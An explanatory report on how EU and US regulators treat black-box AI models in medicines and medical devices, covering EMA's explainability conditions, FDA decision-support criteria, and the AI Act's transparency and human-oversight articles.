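# Black-box models in regulated medicine: explainability requirements and the role of human oversight

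## Black-box models in medicine and who reviews them

A black-box model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, even with full access to its internal numbers. Companies and hospitals use such models to grade tissue samples, flag suspicious scans, predict which patients will react badly to a drug, and check vials on a production line. Many predict well. When a company wants to use one for a regulated purpose, a regulator has to decide whether to accept a model that works in tests even though nobody can explain exactly how.

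Two documents set out much of the current thinking on black-box models in the regulation of medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, published its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* in 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in 2025 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Regulators generally want some mix of explanation, documentation, testing and human oversight (arrangements for a person to review, override or stop a model's output), though they do not all mean the same thing by "explainable" or "interpretable".

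### What a trained model is

A model here is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. In machine learning, a computer sets these parameters by working through data, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules.

Some models built from data are simple enough to use at a bedside. Doctors use one, the CURB-65 score, to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. The patient gets one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A 70-year-old with raised urea and none of the other signs scores two. A doctor who distrusts that result can see where the two points came from and can, for instance, have the urea measured again. CURB-65 is a transparent model, one simple enough for a person to trace how it reaches each output.

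A deep neural network that classifies images processes many numbers even for a small picture. A colour photograph of tissue, 224 pixels on each side, contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by parameters called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. After many layers, the network produces a single number, such as 0.83 for "inflamed". Such a network commonly has millions of weights. An assessor could print all of them and repeat every multiplication, and still not know what about the tissue raised the score.

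### Training, testing and freezing

To train an image model, developers collect examples with known answers, such as biopsy photographs that pathologists have graded. The computer runs the model on some of these examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Developers usually train several versions and use other examples to choose between them.

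Machine-learning engineers call that further portion the validation set, but in medicines development "validation" normally means showing that a method works. EMA warns readers about the two meanings, and the FDA avoids the word here and writes "tuning data".

Good results on training data prove little, because a model can overfit, meaning it learns details of those particular examples that do not hold for others. To detect overfitting, developers keep a held-out test set that they use only to measure final performance. EMA expects the developer to run the finished model on this set once. If the result is poor and the developer revises the model, the next version needs a completely new test set, because the old one has already influenced the design.

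Test data is hard to keep separate from development data. The same patient may appear in two clinical databases without anyone noticing, or the developers may already know how a large study turned out. In both cases, information from the test leaks into development and makes the model look better than it is. The FDA suggests taking test data from a different clinical trial or health system. The choice of performance measure also matters. If 99% of the test cases are healthy, a model that labels every case healthy is 99% accurate but detects no disease.

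A frozen model has fixed parameters and no longer learns from new data, so the assessor can judge a version that will not change. In a pivotal trial, the late-stage trial on which a drug's approval mainly depends, EMA wants the company to freeze the model and all data-processing steps before the company learns which patients received which treatment. If the company makes an unplanned change after that, the results no longer count as confirmatory evidence. The agency is more flexible about software that sorts reports of side effects after a drug is on the market. These models may keep learning, provided the company validates and monitors them.

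A frozen model can still perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or the patients in one country are older. A model is robust if its performance stays acceptable when patients, sites, equipment or time period change. Developers cannot show that a model is robust in every situation, so regulators accept it for a specific context of use, which defines the exact task, population, equipment and user.

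The FDA illustrates the idea with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now proposes a model that predicts each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that people at low risk can go home. In this context of use, the model's prediction alone determines who stays. If a doctor also examined each participant before discharge, the context of use would be different, and the company would have to justify the model again even though its parameters were unchanged.

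### Models that produce evidence for a drug

Regulators encounter models in three settings, each with different reviewers. In the first, a company uses a model to produce or analyse data about a medicine, for example to pick trial participants or to measure whether their disease has improved.

In the EU, national medicines agencies review applications to run clinical trials, and the EMA's scientific committees assess applications to market many new medicines. Applicants submit the model as part of a much larger file. For a late-stage trial, the EMA expects the statistical analysis plan to describe the data processing and the frozen model in detail. When the stakes are high, assessors may also request the full model architecture, the development and testing logs, and the training data, unless the EMA has already qualified the method. A developer can apply for a qualification opinion, the agency's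 formal acceptance of a method for a stated context of use in drug development, before any particular drug depends on the model.

EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the uses of AI that companies discussed with European regulators during 2025, including predicting clinical outcomes, selecting patients, assessing endpoints and simulating trials. Most of these discussions took place in early meetings, such as those of the agency's Innovation Task Force, and fewer in formal advice procedures. EMA also published a qualification opinion on one medical imaging tool in 2025.

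In the US the reviewers are the FDA's drug and biologics centres. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company writes a credibility assessment plan, which describes the question the model addresses, the context of use, the risk, the model, its data and the proposed tests. After the tests it writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any departures from the plan. The company and the FDA agree in advance whether the report is submitted with the application or kept on file for inspection. The agency may request very little for some low-risk models, and everything in the plan and more for high-risk ones. Between 2016 and the release of the draft, the FDA handled more than 500 drug and biological submissions with AI components.

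Since 16 November 2026, the FDA (2026) has used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what it previously called AI, under an executive order. Its earlier guidance remains in effect as written, and the change in terms places no new requirements on companies.

### Models that are medical devices

Software that helps to diagnose or treat an individual patient may count as a medical device, in which case separate law applies. In the EU this is the Medical Device Regulation or, for laboratory tests, its companion regulation. The EMA does not decide whether software is a device or which risk class it belongs to. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer submits technical documentation, including clinical evidence, to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check devices. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer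 can put the CE mark on the product.

The two systems overlap when a company uses a device to generate evidence for a drug, or when a drug's official product information refers to a device for choosing the dose. In both cases, EMA also assesses that use of the device. A CE mark may not be enough for a clinical trial, and EMA can expect further proof that the device suits the purpose.

In the US, the FDA reviews devices itself, through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. An FDA bulletin names three routes to market. Premarket approval, the most demanding, is for devices of the highest risk. A De Novo request is for a new type of device of low or moderate risk. Most AI devices take the third route, a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A study of FDA records through the end of 2025, described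 in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that the number of AI devices has grown rapidly, mainly in diagnostic specialties that work with images.

In a statement published in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the FDA said its premarket review covers overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were suitably diverse for the intended use. Outsiders can look up individual decisions in the agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which used generative AI.

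### Models in the factory

Drug makers also use models to control production. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The factory separately measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model is not the only safeguard before release.

The reviewers in this setting are mostly inspectors from the national authorities in the EU and FDA investigators in the US, where the FDA's application reviewers also have a part. Much of what they examine stays at the manufacturing site. The FDA expects manufacturers to have detailed plans for monitoring and retesting a model available there, and to include a summary in the marketing application when the model is specific to a product or process.

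In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, released for consultation a draft of *Annex 22* to the rules on good manufacturing practice, which would give European inspectors a dedicated text on AI models. It would require manufacturers to keep a description of the model's intended use, the test plan, the test data and records of who had access to them, even if an outside supplier built the model. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only frozen models that always give the same output for the same input.

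That restriction may loosen. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the EMA began to reassess it after companies supported generative AI during the consultation, and scheduled a workshop for the summer of 2026. Until the annex is final, the general rules on computerised systems in Annex 11 apply, though European Pharmaceutical Review points out that they were not written with machine learning in mind.

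### High patient risk and high regulatory impact

How closely the EMA examines a model depends on the harm its errors could cause. The agency distinguishes two kinds of harm, and uses the term "high patient risk" when errors affect someone's safety. For example, a model that sets doses in an early trial falls into this category because a wrong output could poison a participant the same day.

"High regulatory impact" means that an error could substantially affect a regulator's decision. Suppose a model grades biopsies in a late-stage trial, and those grades are the primary endpoint, the main result that determines whether the trial succeeds. A wrong grade may not affect the patient who gave the biopsy, but enough wrong grades in one direction could lead the agency to approve a drug that does not work.

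EMA puts any model that guides who should receive an approved medicine, or at what dose, under both headings. A model that searches for new drug candidates can have low regulatory impact if a poor result affects only the developer, but its impact is no longer low once its results become part of the evidence for approval.

### Why regulators want explanations

Regulators ask for explanations partly to find errors that a test score can hide. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one portable machine, a network could predict severe illness from traces of that machine in the image, and score well until somebody used it elsewhere. For image models, EMA therefore wants developers to supply saliency maps or something similar whenever possible. These maps mark the image regions that most influenced the output, and the agency wants them to verify that the model uses relevant parts of the image.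 The PIC/S draft applies the same idea to factories, where someone should review the features behind a decision, such as rejecting a vial, before approving the test results.

Fairness is another concern, and EMA prefers transparent models to strengthen "procedural fairness, accountability and prevention of bias". A model may perform worse for groups that were scarce in its training data, or may rely on a proxy for ethnicity or income. An assessor who could see the basis for a prediction could object to it.

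The law holds people and companies accountable, whatever software they use. The EMA holds the trial sponsor, applicant or manufacturer responsible for ensuring that every algorithm is fit for its purpose. The FDA notes that the quality control unit has final responsibility for product quality in an American drug factory. Someone who must sign for a decision, or defend it after a patient has been harmed, will want some explanation of how it was made.

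A doctor shown a recommended dose also has to judge whether it suits the patient, who may have a condition that was rare in the training data. For models that guide treatment, EMA wants guidance that prescribers can assess critically, and a fallback treatment in case the technology fails.

The FDA also lists the difficulty of understanding how models reach their conclusions as a challenge of AI. The remedy it names is "methodological transparency", by which it means describing in the submission the methods the company used to develop the model. A company can fully describe how it developed a black-box model and still be unable to tell a doctor why one patient received a particular score.

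## What regulators mean by explainability, interpretability and oversight

Section 2.5.5 of the EMA's 2024 reflection paper, "Interpretability and explainability", covers models that nobody can fully explain. The eight-sentence section is easy to misread because the agency uses "interpretable" more narrowly than many other bodies do, and because the main condition concerns a model that the developer does not want to use.

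### Section 2.5.5, clause by clause

EMA's July 2023 draft preferred transparent models "everything else being equal". The final version still prefers them but drops those words. Read literally, the draft used transparency only to choose between two models that perform equally well, while the final version prefers the transparent model even when the black box performs somewhat better. EMA may not have intended so large a change. *AI in clinical trials*, a set of slides by Gabriel Westman that also looks back on the consultation, keeps the phrase. Westman is head of AI at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and belongs to the EMA working party that led the paper.

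EMA then concedes that several of the best-performing model types "allow only limited insight" into how they represent their data. It says a black box "may be acceptable" if developers "substantiate that transparent (i.e., interpretable) models show unsatisfactory performance or robustness".

To meet that condition, a developer must "substantiate", with evidence, that the transparent alternative is unsatisfactory in either performance or robustness. A general remark that neural networks are more accurate is not enough, and neither is evidence that the alternative is merely worse than the black box. Even when the alternative is shown to be unsatisfactory, the black box only "may" be acceptable.

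In the FDA's hypothetical Drug A example, a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose. Suppose the company required in advance that the model catch at least 95% of the people who will have the dangerous reaction. A simple points score catches 96% and a neural network catches 98%. The network performs better, but the score is satisfactory, so on a literal reading the company has no case for the black box. If the score caught 96% in one country and 70% in another, the company would have a case based on robustness. EMA gives no figure for "unsatisfactory", but it says elsewhere in the paper that thresholds set in advance and tied to the context of use make a model's performance more credible.

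The EMA still expects a developer who meets the condition to provide a general rationale for the model and detailed information on its architecture, training metrics, validation and test results, and hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the number of layers, that developers choose before training. The agency also expects a monitoring and risk management plan, written in advance, "for mitigating non-transparency issues". It recommends that developers discuss all this with it in detail, either when they apply for a qualification opinion or in a scientific advice procedure, where it answers questions about a planned development.

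In the rest of the section, EMA says developers should use explainable AI methods "whenever possible" so that people can review and monitor a black box. It names SHAP and LIME, two methods that give each input a share of a prediction, and wants results both for the model as a whole and for individual predictions while the model is in use. For image models, it wants saliency maps or similar pictures. In the draft, EMA recommended such methods for review and monitoring in general, but in the final version it tied them to black-box models.

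These explanations are required in addition to the other conditions, so a developer who supplies an excellent SHAP analysis still has to show that a transparent model falls short. Testing is also stricter. Elsewhere in the paper, EMA says that models for high-risk or high-impact uses should be tested on newly collected data that represents the future context of use, and it specifically mentions non-transparent models meant for late-stage trials. Westman writes that a black box may be acceptable if it is needed for performance or robustness, but that it requires "a more rigid validation/test protocol".

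None of the eight sentences mentions human oversight.

In the slides, Westman also stresses that the reflection paper is not a regulatory guidance document. It describes the agency's current thinking. A company could depart from it, but would then have to persuade the agency in another way that its model is fit for purpose.

### Three definitions in the EMA glossary

The paper's glossary defines explainability as the ability of systems "to provide, often indirect, forms of explanation for their actions". Interpretability means being able "to trace the system's exact behaviour and output" in a way a human user can understand. Transparency means being able "to fully trace information flow within a model".

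The CURB-65 pneumonia score is interpretable in this sense because a doctor can see where every point came from. A neural network that predicts the same risk is not interpretable, but it can be partly explainable. For example, a SHAP analysis might show that urea contributed most to one patient's prediction. This is useful but indirect, because it doesn't show how the network combined urea with the other inputs.

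EMA's definition of transparency works only if it is read together with its other definitions, so that a transparent model is one that a person can both trace and understand. Taken literally, the definition would include a network that nobody understands, because an assessor with all of the network's weights can trace the information flow in full. EMA cannot mean this, because in section 2.5.5 it writes "transparent (i.e., interpretable)" and contrasts such models with black boxes.

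EMA also changed a verb in its definition of interpretability, from the property to "communicate" the system's exact behaviour in the 2023 draft to the property to "trace" it in the final paper. A developer might have argued under the draft wording that a model with a sufficiently good written account of its behaviour was interpretable, but the final wording requires that somebody be able to follow the behaviour itself. Both versions treat interpretability as a property of the system, so a company cannot make a model interpretable by hiring a reviewer.

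### The Sidley reading

In October 2024 Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, two lawyers at Sidley Austin, summarised the EMA's paper for companies in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI in the Medicinal Product Lifecycle*. They correctly report that the EMA accepts some black boxes and wants developers to discuss them with the agency, but their account of what the agency wants in return differs from its own. They write that when a full explanation is impossible, users of AI may instead have to show "interpretability". By this they mean that users "substantiate" human oversight and openness about the questions that arise if a model fails to perform or is not robust enough.

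Most of the important words in the lawyers' own sentence also appear in the EMA's condition, including "substantiate", "performance" (as "perform") and "robustness" (as "robust"). The lawyers seem to have shortened the condition and, in doing so, applied its words to different things.

In the EMA's sentence, the interpretable model is the transparent one, which the developer has tried and set aside. In the Sidley summary, interpretability is something people show about the black box. That makes little sense under the EMA's glossary, because a model whose exact behaviour a person can trace would not be a black box and would not need the exception.

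The Sidley summary also changes which model lacks robustness. The EMA treats the transparent alternative's lack of robustness as a reason to allow the black box. In the summary, the black box itself appears to lack robustness, and human oversight is the response. A developer with a weak black box would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two texts. Suppose the network for Drug A misses reactions at hospitals that use a different laboratory analyser. A reader of the summary might keep the network and ask a doctor to check its predictions. A reader of section 2.5.5 would see that the company can no longer justify the network by its robustness and must fix its performance before anybody discusses explanations.

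The two texts also rank the concepts differently. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou describe explainability as a "gold standard" for fairness, accountability and the prevention of bias, with interpretability as the fallback. EMA cites the same three aims as reasons to prefer a transparent, interpretable model. In EMA's approach, developers add explainability methods when the model is not transparent.

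The law firm's summary is only one bullet point in a short note to clients, and "a model" could conceivably refer to the transparent one. Even then, readers could not tell from the summary that the developer has to compare the black box with a transparent model. Another firm's summary, Bird & Bird's *EMA's finalised reflection paper on the use of AI*, is closer to the agency's text. It reports only that the agency endorses black boxes "in certain instances", as it had in the draft, and does not describe oversight as a way for a black box to qualify.

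### What human oversight can contribute

The Sidley reading has some support elsewhere in the reflection paper. The EMA does not define the "non-transparency issues" that the risk plan should mitigate, and human review is an obvious way to mitigate some of them. A company could have a physician check every prediction close to the cut-off, or have specialists regularly grade a sample of cases by hand and compare their grades with the model's. The EMA lists the second method, manual classification of sampled data, among the ways to monitor a model after deployment.

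The agency also wants a risk management plan for all models, "especially" those with no human in the loop, where no person reviews the output before it takes effect. This suggests that it sees human review as lowering the risk. The plan has to cover the likely ways the model could fail, the consequences of a wrong prediction, and how someone would decide to suspend the model and then do so.

"Human agency and oversight" is also the first of the paper's seven ethical principles, which EMA takes from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The agency wants a "human-centric approach" to guide all development and use of AI. Its explanation of this approach extends beyond a person checking outputs to active measures during data collection and modelling. EMA also asks developers to include the reported experiences of users and patients when they evaluate a tool that interacts with them.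 Developers should also plan for "oversight by design" early on.

The agency does rely heavily on people in one case, when companies use AI to draft or translate product information. It wants them to do this only under "close human supervision", with checks that the text is correct before submission. Relying on a reviewer is reasonable here because the reviewer can compare a sentence about side effects with the trial data without knowing how the language model produced it. A doctor reviewing a predicted risk of a future reaction, however, has no correct answer to compare it with.

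The draft *Annex 22* on AI in drug factories makes a similar division. According to PharmTech (2026), the draft excludes generative AI from critical applications but allows it in non-critical work, where qualified staff are responsible for confirming that the output is suitable. Human review therefore makes generative AI acceptable under the draft, but only where a mistake matters less.

A developer can therefore include human oversight in the file for a black-box model, and probably should if the model affects patients. Oversight belongs in the risk management plan and does not replace the comparison with a transparent model, the test results or the explanations.

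### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general law on AI, links interpretation and oversight much more closely. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou note that the EMA intended its paper to align with the Act, and the Act's language may have influenced their summary. The relevant articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Simmons & Simmons' *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) points out that this excludes most uses of AI in developing medicines.

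Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers, the organisations or people who use a system in their work. A high-risk system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The system must also come with instructions, which the European Commission's *Article 13* describes as clear and comprehensive.

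Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. The EMA's definition is much more demanding, because a person has to be able to trace the system's exact behaviour. Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a score of 0.83. According to the instructions, about 83 of every 100 test patients with such a score had the disease, and the developer tested the software only on adults. A doctor can interpret this score and use it sensibly without knowing how the network produced it. The software could plausibly meet much of what Article 13 requires and still be a black box to the EMA.

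Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to design them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, and to disregard it, override it or stop the system. Each of these requirements applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

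Under the Act, effective oversight depends partly on being able to interpret the output. The Sidley summary reverses this, treating oversight as the way to show interpretability. A company that assigned a doctor to oversee a score the doctor could not interpret would still have a transparency problem under Article 13, and probably an oversight problem under Article 14.

### How other bodies define the terms

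Standards bodies and regulators have not agreed on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, which causes some of the confusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both terms in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability.

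The FDA's public glossary for digital health and AI takes or adapts its definitions from public sources such as standards organisations and published literature. The FDA states that the glossary is educational and is not guidance or policy, so applicants cannot treat its entries as requirements. In 2024, the FDA also described explainability in transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning, which it published with the Canadian and British regulators. The table paraphrases the definitions.

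| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| EMA reflection paper | A system's capacity to give explanations of its actions, often indirect ones | The possibility of tracing the system's exact behaviour and output in a way a user understands |
| NIST framework | A representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's intended purpose |
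| ISO/IEC 22989 | A system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand | No separate definition |
| FDA device principles, with Canada and the UK | The degree to which someone can explain the model's logic in a way a person understands | No separate definition |

The EMA and NIST definitions differ most. NIST uses "explainability" for how a model works internally and "interpretability" for what its output means to the person who receives it. The EMA uses "interpretability" for tracing the internal mechanism. The hospital software with the well-explained score of 0.83 could be interpretable in NIST's sense but not in the EMA's. The AI Act, which refers to interpreting "a system's output", is closer to NIST's usage.

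Someone who learned the vocabulary from NIST or the Act could easily read section 2.5.5 as asking for outputs that make sense to a trained user, and conclude that good instructions and a competent reviewer would be enough. A company that submits the same model to the EMA and the FDA should define "explainability" and "interpretability" in its documents and describe what it can show, for instance that a pharmacist can recalculate every score by hand, or that only a SHAP analysis is available.

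### Guidance since the reflection paper

The EMA does not appear to have revised the reflection paper. The update log on its *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan* page runs to 11 November 2026 and lists no new version, although it does not cover changes to linked documents.

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published ten short principles, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, developers should consider interpretability, explainability and predictive performance together when they design a model, and give users and patients plain-language information about its "interpretability or explainability". The principles do not define either term, state a preference for transparent models or set conditions for black boxes, so section 2.5.5 remains the more specific text.

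In the principles, the agencies also want performance assessments to cover "the complete system including human-AI interactions". A developer who relies on a reviewer to catch the model's mistakes therefore needs evidence of how well the reviewer and the model perform together, as well as test results for the model alone.

In February 2026, EMA and the FDA were working to compare their terms and agree on common ones where possible, given that legal definitions differ between jurisdictions, according to notes from a meeting with industry that month (EMA, 2026). By June, the agencies expected to publish a joint glossary in the last quarter of the year, according to the notes of the next meeting (EMA, 2026).

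At the June meeting, Westman reported that a concept paper on AI in clinical development was being prepared for public consultation and that the guidance was planned for 2027. The EMA is also preparing a question-and-answer document on using AI to monitor the safety of medicines, and expects to consult on a draft in spring 2027. Industry representatives asked for that document to cover human oversight and transparency. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require the agency to produce AI guidance for most stages of a medicine's life.

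Companies have asked for templates, checklists and worked examples. At the February meeting, regulators warned them not to expect very detailed rules, because many of the answers depend on the context in which a company uses its model.

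## Working out which rules apply

How much a developer has to explain, and to whom, depends on which law covers the intended use. In American clinics, a good explanation can keep some software out of device regulation. In European clinics, the duty to explain applies in addition to device regulation. In European drug factories, draft rules would make explanations part of testing the model.

### Decision-support software in the United States

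The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency reads that law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
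2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Many black boxes are regulated as devices because they analyse medical images. The FDA counts scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, and even ordinary photographs if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. The developer of an image network cannot avoid device regulation by explaining the network well. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can still be exempt, because the report is medical information. The agency draws a similar line for measurements. One blood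 glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

Under the criterion on recommendations, the FDA expects software to offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under FDA oversight as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device.

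### What the clinician has to be able to review

To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the following in the software or its labelling:

- the intended use, the intended users and the patients the software is for;
- the input data, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
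- for the individual patient, the relevant information and any known gaps, such as a missing or corrupted input.

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the people in it resemble their own patients. The study results should show where the algorithm is untested or performs unevenly. This applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. The agency also warns against overloading users with information and suggests putting what matters most to the decision first. Some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

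Unlike the EMA's definition of interpretability, nothing on the list requires a clinician to trace the model's exact behaviour. The FDA names machine learning among the approaches that a developer might summarise. A black-box model could in principle pass, but one of the FDA's examples shows how easily it could fail.

In that example, software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the clinician has enough time to think. The FDA still classes the software as a device because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the record or the report, whether the development and validation data were independent, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which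 key variables influenced the recommendations.

The developer could address the first two problems with better documentation. To supply the missing key variables for a neural network, the developer would need something like a SHAP analysis, and the agency does not say whether that would be enough. In the three examples that pass, the software applies practice guidelines, searches a database of clinical studies, or compares a lung patient's daily step count with those of similar patients. A clinician can look up a guideline or read a study, but the developer of a neural network would have no comparable example to point to.

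Software without a black box can also count as a device. The FDA describes a tool that ranks depression treatments using outcomes reported in clinical studies. It is a device because users cannot get the full study reports and the tool does not show which studies best match the patient.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion on independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to carry one out. This applies to simple models as well as black boxes. In one example, a radiologist scores the head scan of a patient with a suspected stroke, and software uses a scoring algorithm to indicate whether to start a particular drug. The software would be a device even if a doctor could recalculate the result by hand.

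The agency's reason is automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, where users cannot weigh other information properly. It cites a single source for this, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from an aerospace conference. The agency also considers how far the software automates the task.

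### What happens to software that fails

Software that fails any of the four criteria can still reach the market, but it remains a device under the FDA's rules, which the agency chooses not to enforce for some low-risk software. The developer of the mammography tool could therefore disclose more and try to show the key variables, or keep the black box and take it through device review, where the FDA examines evidence that the product is safe and effective. An individual clinician could not easily do that.

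The decision-support guidance does not set out what a device application must contain, but the FDA's 2024 transparency principles for machine-learning devices give some idea of what the agency wants. They describe transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "When available" leaves room for devices whose logic nobody can explain. The principles are not binding, but a developer who chooses device review should expect to give users much of the information on the decision-support list.

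The FDA's public list of AI devices supports the same conclusion. Many entries are for software that analyses images, and a good share of these probably rely on neural networks whose workings no clinician can trace.

### AI evidence in American drug applications

A different FDA document applies when a model produces evidence about a drug. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 concerns information that supports decisions on safety, effectiveness or quality (Federal Register, 2025). It covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, monitoring after approval, and manufacturing, but not drug discovery (Big Molecule Watch, *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It therefore does not apply when a company uses a black box only to choose which molecules to test.

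Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes the framework as a seven-step process for establishing whether a model's output is credible for a specific context of use. The company states the question the model will help to answer, defines the context of use and assesses the model's risk. It then plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

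Risk depends on model influence, which is the weight the model's output carries beside other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision could do. In the hypothetical Drug A example, both are high because the model's output alone determines who can go home. Adding a doctor's examination would reduce the model's influence and change how much evidence the FDA wants about the model, though it would not make the model easier to explain.

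Unlike section 2.5.5 of the EMA's reflection paper, the draft does not require developers to show that a transparent model is unsatisfactory. The FDA relies more on the company's description of its methods. Assessors can study that description for weeks and send questions, whereas a clinician using decision-support software may have a few minutes.

Comments on the FDA's draft guidance were due by 7 April 2025. In July 2026 the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft, so companies have been planning their submissions around a text that could change.

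### Medical devices under two European laws

Making software explainable does not exempt it from device regulation in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to software with a medical purpose, and the AI Act adds duties if the software is a high-risk AI system. Article 6(1) of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an independent body.

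Annex I includes the MDR and its companion regulation for laboratory tests. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the vast majority of AI devices need assessment by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category. A device's classification does not depend on whether anyone can explain its model.

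The manufacturer of a high-risk device has to comply with both the AI Act and EU medical device law. One integrated assessment procedure covers both, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. The notified body would therefore also examine whether users can interpret the device's output and oversee its operation, as Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require.

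These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed them for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. For high-risk systems in the Act's separate list of uses, such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legislators said they postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

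Some black boxes will have longer than that. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text as Parliament adopted it, describes a grace period for existing products. A manufacturer that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. A manufacturer with a frozen network could therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged, even if a redesigned version would be easier to interpret.

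#### The place of the device rules in the Act

The medical device rules remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, although Parliament had proposed moving them to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, and legislators write corresponding requirements into the product laws instead. The final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device industry association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and says the association had wanted a single set of rules for devices.

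A move to Section B would probably have changed less for developers than the dispute suggests. Team-NB argues that after such a move, legislators would have transferred the same requirements into the device regulations. Developers would then have faced similar transparency and oversight demands under a different law.

The Omnibus gives the European Commission a way to remove duplicate duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Under the Council of the European Union text, the articles it may limit include Articles 13 and 14. The Commission might decide, for instance, that the device rules on instructions for use already cover part of Article 13. Until it adopts such limits, manufacturers have to plan for both laws in full.

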